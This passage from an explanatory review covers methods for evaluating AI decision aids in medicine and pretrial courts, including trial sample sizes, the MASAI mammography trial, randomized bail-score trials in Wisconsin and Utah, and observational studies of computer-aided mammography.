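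Even perfect blinding wouldn't stop better-written notes from earning higher ratings for the same care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that can reduce this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the plans without knowing which had AI help. A physician on site can compare a plan with the patient instead of only with the rest of the note, as a remote rater must. The researchers also used laboratory tests.

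### How many patients a trial needs

Cluster randomization has a price in sample size. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the tenth one adds less information than a patient of someone new. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the number of patients needed:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

The correlation is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The trial had about 91 patients per clinician, so an assumed correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial therefore needs nearly twice as many patients as it would if the correlation were zero.

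The number of patients needed before allowing for clustering depends on the two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For 80 percent power at the usual 0.05 threshold, it is roughly:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, this gives about 10,800 patients per group. The table shows what clustering adds.

| Correlation within clinicians | Design effect | Patients needed per group |
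|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10,800 |
| 0.0055 | 1.5 | 16,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 20,500 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 30,200 |

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and planned to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 percent. The trial was about the right size for that. But halving failures was an ambitious target for an alert whose advice clinicians can ignore, in a network that already audited its care. With a design effect of 1.9, the trial had about a 27 percent chance of detecting a fall to 1.5 percent.

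To detect the smaller effect, the trial needed more clinicians, around 225 per group at 91 patients each. Running it for longer wouldn't have been enough, because the design effect grows almost as fast as the sample when each clinician sees more patients. With 52 clinicians per group and a correlation of 0.01, each group could provide at most as much information as 52 / 0.01 = 5,200 independent patients, less than half the number required. Randomizing whole clinics would have reduced contamination further but required an even larger sample, because the design effect would have been 6.8 with 584 patients per clinic and the same correlation.

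Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored it, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That figure fits the rarer outcomes of hospitalization and death better than it fits treatment failures, the outcome NPR applied it to. Hospitalizations and deaths affected about 0.37 percent of control patients, so detecting a one-quarter reduction in them would take roughly 118,000 people before any allowance for clustering. The team considered extending the trial to study these outcomes but decided against it.

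### Process or final outcomes

Before the results came in, Mateen told GeekWire that he didn't know whether the tool would reduce treatment failures, emergency admissions or deaths. The announcement by PATH (2025) also listed fewer missed diagnoses and more treatment plans that followed guidelines, which are process outcomes. The trial's results differ sharply between patient outcomes and process outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues argue that the better notes are strong evidence of better care, which may eventually benefit patients.

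The best argument for measuring process outcomes is that a real improvement in care may change patients' results very little. The 2025 study, taken at face value, found treatment errors in about 7 fewer visits per 100. If one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure (an invented figure), the alert would reduce failures by 0.14 percentage points, from 2.0 to 1.86 percent. Detecting that would take about 143,000 patients per group, before accounting for clustering. So the two studies don't contradict each other. One of the trial's authors pointed out in the University of Birmingham's account that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does.

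Researchers who measure final outcomes can also miss the benefit if they stop looking too soon. Without the alert, the boy with the heart defect would probably have recovered from his cold within 14 days and counted as a success. Patients' actions can be a poor guide to quality, too. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who had received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, against 12.3 percent of those who hadn't. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expect. A trial that counted visits to other clinics as failures could therefore penalize a tool for stopping needless prescriptions.

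The objection is that these process outcomes mostly measure what is written in the notes. The trial found little sign of improvement in the specific decisions it examined. The antibiotic comparison, with 315 patients, is too small to be informative, but the hypertension comparison covered more than 5,500 adults. If the alert had been catching many missed cases, new hypertension diagnoses should have risen, and they didn't. Antibiotic spending did fall by 15 cents per patient, which points to a change in care and exceeds the model's cost of 4 cents per patient. However, the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

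There is good evidence that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote, weaker evidence that it improved what they did, and none yet that it improved patients' health. The evidence on the process of care would be more persuasive if it came from steps that other research has linked to health and that are recorded somewhere other than the clinician's note. Unlike a tidier treatment plan, giving oxygen to a child with low oxygen levels would qualify, because the clinic can check it against equipment and supplies.

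Researchers can also study final outcomes with fewer patients by enrolling those at higher risk. If treatment would otherwise fail in 10 percent of high-risk patients, a trial needs about 2,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering, to detect a one-quarter reduction, compared with 10,800 at a 2 percent rate. The result would apply only to high-risk patients, not to everyone who comes in with a cough, but a missed warning matters most for high-risk patients.

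### A trial that asks whether AI is no worse

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening avoided several of these difficulties. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial used AI to score each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms, but the radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back. In the first 80,000 women, this approach reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

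The hospital's image system randomized each woman after her mammogram. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Differences in skill between radiologists therefore largely cancel out, and the trial avoids most of the loss of statistical power that clustering causes. Radiologists might still have carried habits from one group to the other. But a risk score for one woman's mammogram gives no information about the next woman's, unlike a reminder to count breaths, which applies to every child with a cough.

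Because the AI saves work, it can be worth using even if it finds no more cancers, as long as it doesn't miss many more. MASAI was therefore a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. The researchers accepted at most 20 percent more interval cancers, which at the control group's rate is one extra for about every 2,800 women.

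Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 and 93 cancers, given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI met the test's 20 percent margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 percent. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

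*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. Some of the women with these extra detections will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those also raises sensitivity. None of the trial's analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Detection is therefore closer to a process outcome, so the trial's designers were right to make interval cancers the main outcome.

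The AI Consult trial can't support the same kind of claim about safety. Agweyu and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin in advance, and they warn against reading the lack of a significant difference as proof of equal safety. For treatment failure, the upper limit of 1.08 would have fallen within a 20 percent margin, but a margin chosen after seeing the result proves little. For hospitalization and death, the interval extends to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the alert nearly doubled the odds.

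### Interruptive alerts in 54 trials

In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues reviewed 54 randomized trials of medical AI, not including MASAI or the AI Consult trial. They classified 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Many tested kinds of AI other than prediction and decision support, such as chatbots for patients. Of the 15 or so trials of prediction and decision support, about three quarters were positive (the paper gives both 11 of 15 and 10 of 14).

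The neutral results came mostly from trials where clinicians received the AI's output as an interruptive alert or an extra risk score. In one trial with 288,832 clinical interactions, a system identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as usual practice, but clinicians accepted only 22 percent of its alerts, and later measures of care didn't improve. In another, anesthesia risk scores didn't help clinicians predict complications after surgery. By contrast, a pneumonia tool that was part of the normal workflow in emergency departments was associated with 38 percent lower odds of death within 30 days.

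This fits the falling use of Shaked in Haifa and the experience with AI Consult, where clinicians acted fully on only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. But Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that they noticed the pattern by comparing different trials, none of which tested it directly. They rated the pneumonia trial at high risk of bias and the large trial of missing diagnoses at low risk, so study quality may partly explain the contrast. The choice of outcome could also matter. In a successful trial, AI-triggered prompts increased the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. Those prompts also asked clinicians to do something, but the researchers measured the step that the prompts encouraged, not what happened to patients afterwards.

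A direct test would keep the AI's advice the same and randomize how clinicians receive it. Some might get a pop-up, while others might find the suggested test or drug already entered in the order form, where they can accept or delete it. Clinicians would probably follow more of the advice when it is already entered, including the 4 percent or so that is unsafe, so the researchers would have to count the harms from following bad suggestions as well as the benefits.

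## Randomized trials in courts

Trials in clinics can compare patients' outcomes across groups, and most of those outcomes can be observed whatever the clinician decided. Judges' decisions are harder to evaluate because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe how that defendant would have behaved after release. Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah show how much researchers can still learn about a score that advises judges.

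### The pretrial decision and the score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge should avoid jail unless release is too risky. The main risks are that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge can accept a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, or require *cash bail*, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. Some defendants pay the bail, so requiring it doesn't always lead to jail.

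The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the judge a rating from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore. The trials tested the ratings and the recommendation together, and this section calls the combination "the score".

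The PSA is far simpler than a language model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers. It also cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. A judge who made the best possible use of such a score would still misjudge many defendants.

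### Outcomes that the decision hides

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Each defendant has one outcome that would follow a signature bond and another that would follow cash bail, and researchers see only one of them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) judges decisions by the outcome that would follow a signature bond. It counts a signature bond as correct if the defendant would stay out of trouble after receiving one, and cash bail as correct if the defendant would get into trouble after a signature bond.

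A judge can make two kinds of error. In a *failed release*, the judge accepts a signature bond and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. Researchers can find these errors in court records. In a case of *needless bail*, the judge requires cash from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it, but researchers can't tell from the records which cases these are. They also can't safely infer what these defendants would have done from released defendants with similar criminal histories, because the judge may have set bail for a reason that isn't in the data.

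Ben-Michael and colleagues get around much of this by randomizing whether the judge sees the score. Their method needs three main assumptions:

1. Chance decides which cases come with the score, and every case could have ended up in either group.
2. The score affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaved differently as a result.
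3. Showing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decision in another.

A hypothetical trial illustrates their consequences. It has 1,000 cases in each group and measures only whether the defendant returns to court.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, defendant returned | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Signature bond, defendant missed court (failed release) | 140 | 150 | +10 |
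| Cash bail | 300 | 260 | −40 |
| Cash bail that was needless | 30 to 290 | 0 to 260 | −30 |
| All errors | 170 to 430 | 150 to 410 | −20 |

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 defendants in each group would have returned on a signature bond, but randomization makes the number the same in both groups, apart from chance. It must be at least 590, because that many did return in the second group, and at most 850, because 150 in that group didn't. Needless bail is this unknown number minus the defendants who were released and returned. The unknown number cancels out when we subtract one group from the other, so the difference is exactly 30 even though each group's own figure could be almost anything:

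change in errors = change in failed releases − change in successful releases = 10 − 30 = −20

The same approach works when one error is worse than the other. If needless bail is *c* times as bad as a failed release, the change in total loss is 10 − 30*c*, so using the score reduces total loss whenever *c* is more than one third.

The trial has no group in which the score decides alone, but researchers can compute its recommendation for every case and look at where the judge disagreed. For the judge-alone group, the cases might divide like this:

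| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Returned | Missed court | Extra errors if the score had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 550 | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 150 | 110 | 40 | +70 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 50 | Hidden | Hidden | −50 to +50 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 250 | Hidden | Hidden | 0 |

In the second row, the score would have set needless bail for 110 people and avoided 40 failed releases, for a net 70 extra errors. In the third row, the score could have been right about anywhere from none to all 50 people. In total, the score alone would make between 20 and 120 more errors than the judge. Researchers can't calculate the exact difference, but the whole range favors the judge. If the third row had 100 cases instead of 50, the range would include zero, and researchers couldn't tell whether the score or the judge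 made fewer errors. The full method can narrow the range by also using outcomes from the other group. The same calculation works for any other rule that researchers can apply to the stored cases, including one created after the trial.

### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County ran its trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the score if the number was even. This is alternation rather than true randomization, but prosecutors couldn't see the numbers in advance, and the two groups had similar characteristics. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

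The accuracy results come from interim data on the first arrests of 1,891 people, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Seeing the score had some effect on the judge, whose decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without it and 75.5 percent with it. But the score made the judge more lenient in some cases and harsher in others, and the number of signature bonds was 705 in each group, out of 943 cases without the score and 948 with it.

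Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors. The next table applies the simple version of their method to counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data. Figures are in percentage points, and rounding affects some totals.

| Outcome | Change in failed releases | Change in needless bail | Change in all errors | Margin of error on the total |
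|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | ±7.4 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | ±7.3 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | ±5.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and adjusting for defendants' characteristics probably narrows these margins a little, but the trial could still have missed an improvement of several percentage points. Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and Imai and colleagues call this finding only suggestive.

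The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail more often, in 36 percent of cases compared with about 25 percent for the judge. For violent crime, the data support the judge's decisions over the score's as long as needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a failed release. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. The paper's introduction also reports that the score alone makes significantly more errors on missed court dates when both errors count equally, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold above 1. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not support using the score alone at any of them.

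For violent crime, this result is largely due to how rare the outcome is. Suppose 5 percent of defendants would commit a violent crime after release. A rule that sets bail for 36 percent of defendants must be needlessly harsh in at least 31 percent of all cases, while a rule that releases everyone is wrong in only 5 percent. When both errors count equally and the outcome is rare, the more lenient decision maker will usually make fewer errors, even if it is no better at predicting who would commit a violent crime.

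The researchers also had the language model Llama 3 decide each case from the facts that go into the PSA. It set needless bail more often than the judge and made more errors overall. But this older model had only 12 facts about each defendant, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do with the whole file.

Showing the score more selectively wouldn't have helped much either. For new crimes, the best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the score only for defendants with fairly high ratings on both scales and a flag for violence, which would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

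Dane County adopted the score before it had the trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

### The Utah trial

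A trial in four Utah counties was about five times as large as the one in Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests from it. The trial randomized defendants, so anyone the police arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first release decision from files, without a hearing, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score. This makes the second assumption safer than in Wisconsin.

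Judges in Utah were harsher than the score's recommendations. They released 18.3 percent of defendants with no bail when they didn't have the score and 23.6 percent when they did, a difference far too large to be chance. Even with the score, they set bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1 percent of all cases, down from 52.7 percent without it.

Researchers can compare final outcomes without knowing which decisions were right, because they can follow everyone in both groups. Based on the published percentages, about 16 percent of defendants in the group without the score had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 17 percent in the group with it. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so the extra releases caused no clear rise in crime, though a small one is possible.

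By a rough calculation from the same percentages, the score raised failed releases by 0.8 percentage points and cut needless bail by 4.5, so total errors fell by 3.6 points, give or take about 1.7. On these figures, the score improved the judges' decisions if needless bail is at least a fifth as bad as a failed release.

The score may not have helped judges pick the right people to release. About 16 percent of the additional defendants they released were later arrested or cited again, which is close to the rate for defendants in general. Judges might have done as well by releasing a few more people at random. A trial could test this by adding a third group of judges who get no score, only a general reminder that most defendants stay out of trouble.

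*Triage Score* also addresses a weakness in the definition of a correct decision. Under the Wisconsin method, cash bail is correct for anyone who would have offended after release, even if bail wouldn't have stopped them. The newer method distinguishes four types of defendant:

- those who wouldn't offend either way;
- those who would offend only if released;
- those who would offend only if the judge set bail;
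- those who would offend either way.

Bail prevents a crime only for the second type, and it causes one for the third. Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is. But researchers can still estimate the average value of a set of decisions if they define that value as the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened otherwise.

This requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers have data on everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behavior. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files that judges read and used a language model to condense the police accounts into a form they could adjust for. Judges could also search criminal records online, so the researchers may still lack some of the information judges used. The preferred system changed with the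 values the researchers assigned. The more heavily they penalized cash bail, the more often decisions with the score were preferred.

### How much the scores changed

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review mainly covers studies published up to 2025, most from the United States, and they didn't search the literature systematically. The only randomized trial it includes is Wisconsin's, which they call reasonably powered. That trial was large enough to rule out a dramatic improvement, but a gain the size of Utah's would have fallen within its margin of error.

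The Utah result only partly fits their conclusion. Judges released nearly 30 percent more defendants without bail when they had the score, which is not a modest effect for the people released. Yet the judges' response to the score was limited in both states. In Wisconsin, disagreement with the recommendation fell from 30.1 to 24.5 percent of cases, as if judges gave way in about one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In Utah, it fell from 57.7 to 51.7 percent, or about one in ten. The states differed in releases largely because Utah's judges started out much harsher than the score and had more room to move toward release.

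### Whether the trial changes the judge

All these estimates rely on the third assumption, that showing the score in one case doesn't affect other cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful when the same judge sees some cases with the score and some without. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who gets a printout for every second defendant may ignore it altogether, but might have relied on it if it had come every time.

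Raji and Liu describe this with a quantity they call *responsiveness*, the probability that a judge follows the recommendation when it differs from what the judge would have done alone. In earlier work, researchers usually treated it as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it change with the judge's experience during the trial, and propose three models of how this might happen. The first is:

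responsiveness = *b* + *a* × (share of past cases that came with the score)

Here *b* is the judge's starting responsiveness and *a* is how strongly experience affects it. In the second model, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk ratings, because the judge can act on only a limited number. In the third, it falls as the judge sees more mistakes in the score.

Suppose the score is harsher than the judge, and following it every time would raise the share of defendants with cash bail by 10 percentage points. With invented values for the rest, a trial that shows the score in half of each judge's cases gives these results:

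| Model | Measured effect when judges see the score in half their cases | Effect when judges see it in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (*b* = 0.2, *a* = 0.4) | 4.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Limited capacity (*b* = 0.6, *a* = 0.4, half of ratings high) | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Low trust (*b* = 0.6, *a* = 0.4, 30 percent of ratings wrong) | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |

In the first row, the share of differing recommendations that the judge follows is 20 percent plus 0.4 times the share of cases with a score. That is 40 percent when half the cases have a score and 60 percent when all of them do. The trial therefore understates the effect of full use under the first model and overstates it under the other two. The third model doesn't fit bail decisions well, as Raji and Liu acknowledge, because a judge seldom learns how a case turned out before deciding the next one and never learns how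 a detained defendant would have behaved.

Imai and colleagues tested the Wisconsin data for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu point out that the test couldn't have detected this kind of spillover. The test reshuffles which cases came with the score while keeping the overall share at half. After 200 cases, a judge in such a trial will almost always have seen the score in between 43 and 57 percent of them, whatever the order. By then the judge's responsiveness to the score has settled, so reshuffling barely changes it.

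Raji and Liu ran simulations on the Wisconsin cases to see how much the trial design could affect the results. They divided the cases among two or three imaginary judges, used the recorded decisions as the judges' defaults, and generated new decisions from each model 1,000 times. In the exposure model, the measured effect was largest when one judge saw the score in every case and the other in none. The choice of design changed the estimate by as much as a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly changed it for white men. However, the data included only 154 non-white women, and a tenfold change in a tiny effect can still be small.

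The simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, but they aren't evidence that the judge in Wisconsin did. Under the first model, full use could at most double the effect found at half exposure, because that effect is proportional to *b* + *a*/2, which is never less than half of *b* + *a*. For Wisconsin, agreement would rise by up to about 11 points instead of 5.6.

Raji and Liu also describe a threshold version, in which a judge ignores the score until it comes with, say, 60 percent of cases. A trial that provided the score in half of cases would then find no effect, even if providing it in every case had a large one. The Wisconsin judge doesn't seem to fit this extreme version, since agreement did rise.

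All three models assume that judges who don't have the score decide as they would if it had never been introduced. But a judge might learn from the score that an old missed court date matters more than expected, and apply this to later defendants whose scores aren't shown. This is the same contamination as in the Nairobi clinics, and it is a more basic problem for the trial than a change in responsiveness because it changes the comparison group. If only responsiveness changes, comparing the two groups still gives a fair estimate of the effect of showing the score half the time, but a county that plans to use it every time needs to know the effect of always showing it.

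### Randomizing cases, judges, courts or periods

Trials can avoid some of these problems by assigning something larger than a case.

| What chance assigns | What the trial estimates | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases or defendants | Effect of having the score in some of a judge's cases | The same judges decide in both groups | Habits carry over, and judges may treat an occasional score differently |
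| Judges | Effect of having it in every case | Matches full use | Judges differ in leniency, and there are few of them |
| Courts | Effect of adopting it across a court | Includes the reactions of colleagues and lawyers | Even fewer units, with different local practices |
| Time periods | Effect of having it in every case for some weeks at a time | The same judges work under both conditions | Habits carry over from one period to the next |

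The best argument for randomizing cases is precision. Suppose the rates at which judges set bail have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a trial randomizes judges, with 10 in each group, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 9 points, however many cases each judge hears. This clustering problem made the Nairobi trial too small. If a trial with the same judges randomizes cases instead, with 2,000 in each group and a bail rate of 25 percent, the margin is under 3 points.

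Many courts cannot randomize judges. Raji and Liu write that only one judge took part in the Wisconsin trial, although the Dane County Community Justice Council refers to court commissioners in the plural. A trial with a single judge can randomize only cases, defendants or periods.

Randomizing by time period is a reasonable compromise for a small court. A judge might see the score in every case for four weeks and in none for the next four, with the order randomized for each pair of periods. Researchers could exclude the first week of each period, a quarter of the data, to let old habits fade. This wouldn't help if the judge had learned something lasting from the score, because later periods would no longer show how the judge decided before seeing it.

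Larger courts could randomize twice to test whether seeing the score more often changes how judges use it. They would first randomly assign each judge to get the score in a quarter, half or all of their cases, and then randomly select the cases for judges who get it in only some. Economists have used similar designs to study job programs, where helping some job seekers can hurt others. If judges followed the score about equally often at each level, courts could rely with more confidence on trials that randomize only by case. If judges followed it much more often when they saw it in every case, the existing trials would understate its effect in routine use.

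Dane County switched from half exposure to full exposure in January 2020, so researchers could look for a first indication in its records by checking whether judges agreed with the score more often in the following weeks. They would have only a short period to work with, because the pandemic disrupted arrests and court hearings from March.

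## Observation of systems already in use

Once a county or a hospital gives an AI to everyone, as Dane County did in 2020, it no longer has a randomized comparison group. Researchers can still compare records from before and after, or from places with and without the AI. These comparisons are less reliable than a trial because someone chose who got the AI and when, and the reasons for that choice may affect the results.

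### Four designs and their biases

| Design | What researchers compare | Chief bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same sites before and after they adopt the AI | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Staggered rollout | Sites that have the AI and sites still waiting for it | The readiest sites often go first, and effects may grow with time |
| Adopting and non-adopting sites | Sites that chose the AI and sites that didn't | The sites may differ in staff, patients or money |
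| Usage logs | Cases where people used the AI and cases where they didn't | People choose when to use it, often because of the case |

Suppose serious errors fall from 20 to 15 per 100 visits at clinics that adopt an alert, and from 18 to 16 at clinics that don't. Comparing the adopting clinics before and after gives an estimate of 5 errors prevented per 100 visits, while comparing the two groups afterwards gives only 1. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts one group's change from the other's, which gives 3. This estimate is correct only if error rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alert.

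When clinics adopt an alert at different times, comparing new adopters with earlier ones can make a helpful alert look harmful. For example, suppose two clinics each start at 20 errors per 100 visits, and the alert prevents 2 errors per 100 visits in a clinic's first month with it and 6 in its second, as staff learn to use it. Clinic A starts a month before clinic B. In B's first month with the alert, its errors fall by 2 while A's fall by another 4, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison will conclude that the alert raised B's errors by 2. Comparing new adopters only with clinics that don't have the alert yet avoids this mistake.

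Despite these biases, observation is often the only practical way to study rare harms. If an alert seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial the size of the one in Nairobi, with about 4,700 patients in the AI group, has a 37 percent chance of including at least one case. Among a million patients, the alert would seriously harm about 100. Observation can also continue for years after a trial ends, long enough to see whether users lose skills or stop paying attention, and whether *drift* (a gradual change in the cases or the software) makes the AI less accurate.

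### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising studies on prepared sets of mammograms. A later study of this kind, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), had 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women with cancers that earlier screening had missed. With CAD, the share of cancers the radiologists caught rose from 32 to 42 percent, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 17 to 24 percent.

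In that set of cases, CAD led to about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. But about a quarter of the women had cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 have it, the same changes in behavior produce about 140 extra false alarms per extra cancer.

Routine use turned out much like that calculation. In 2007, as the medical news site MDedge reported, Joshua Fenton and his associates published a study of more than 429,000 mammograms. The mammograms came from 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the results before and after were:

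| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The first two changes were statistically significant and the last two were not. The researchers estimated that CAD led radiologists to recall about 157 women for each extra cancer found. The seven facilities had started better than the others at clearing healthy women and ended worse, so a drift back toward the average can't explain the drop. But only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to tell whether it helped radiologists catch more cancers.

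Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for about four fifths of the mammograms. They caught 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and cleared 91.6 percent of healthy women with CAD and 91.4 percent without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain them.

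The team also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. They caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without. One possible reason is that radiologists pay less attention to areas the software hasn't marked. But these radiologists used CAD at some workplaces and not at others, so the women screened with CAD may have differed from those screened without it, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup's results.

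Money probably helped CAD spread faster than the evidence justified. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of the program's screening mammograms. Lehman's team put the national cost at over $400 million a year. Seventeen years after CAD was approved, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of it in a commentary on the team's study, MDedge reported.

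### Newer mammography AI

Developers train newer systems on large numbers of images and can build them to interrupt radiologists far less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied one such system, made by the German company Vara, in the screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tags over half of the mammograms as normal. It also has a "safety net", which shows the radiologist a suspicious area only after she has judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

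The safety net appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. By contrast, Lehman's team calculated that the older software, even on the most optimistic view, made 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). But they chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis, giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely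 to be read with or without the AI.

The adjustment matters a great deal for false alarms. In the raw data, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.4 without it. After adjustment, the figures are 37.4 and 38.3. The claim that the AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. To check for bias, the team analyzed a placebo intervention, which should show no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its margin of error was about 11 percent either way, so some bias could remain.

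Observational studies from the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, have had mixed results. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a 2026 before-and-after comparison of about 46,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 before they started using the AI and 7.0 afterwards, which isn't a significant difference. But the margin of error is about 1.5 per 1,000, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the German one. Radiology Business' *AI bolsters breast radiologists’ cancer detection rate, real world study finds* reports that a study of more than 100,000 examinations at four sites found an increase in the cancer detection rate.

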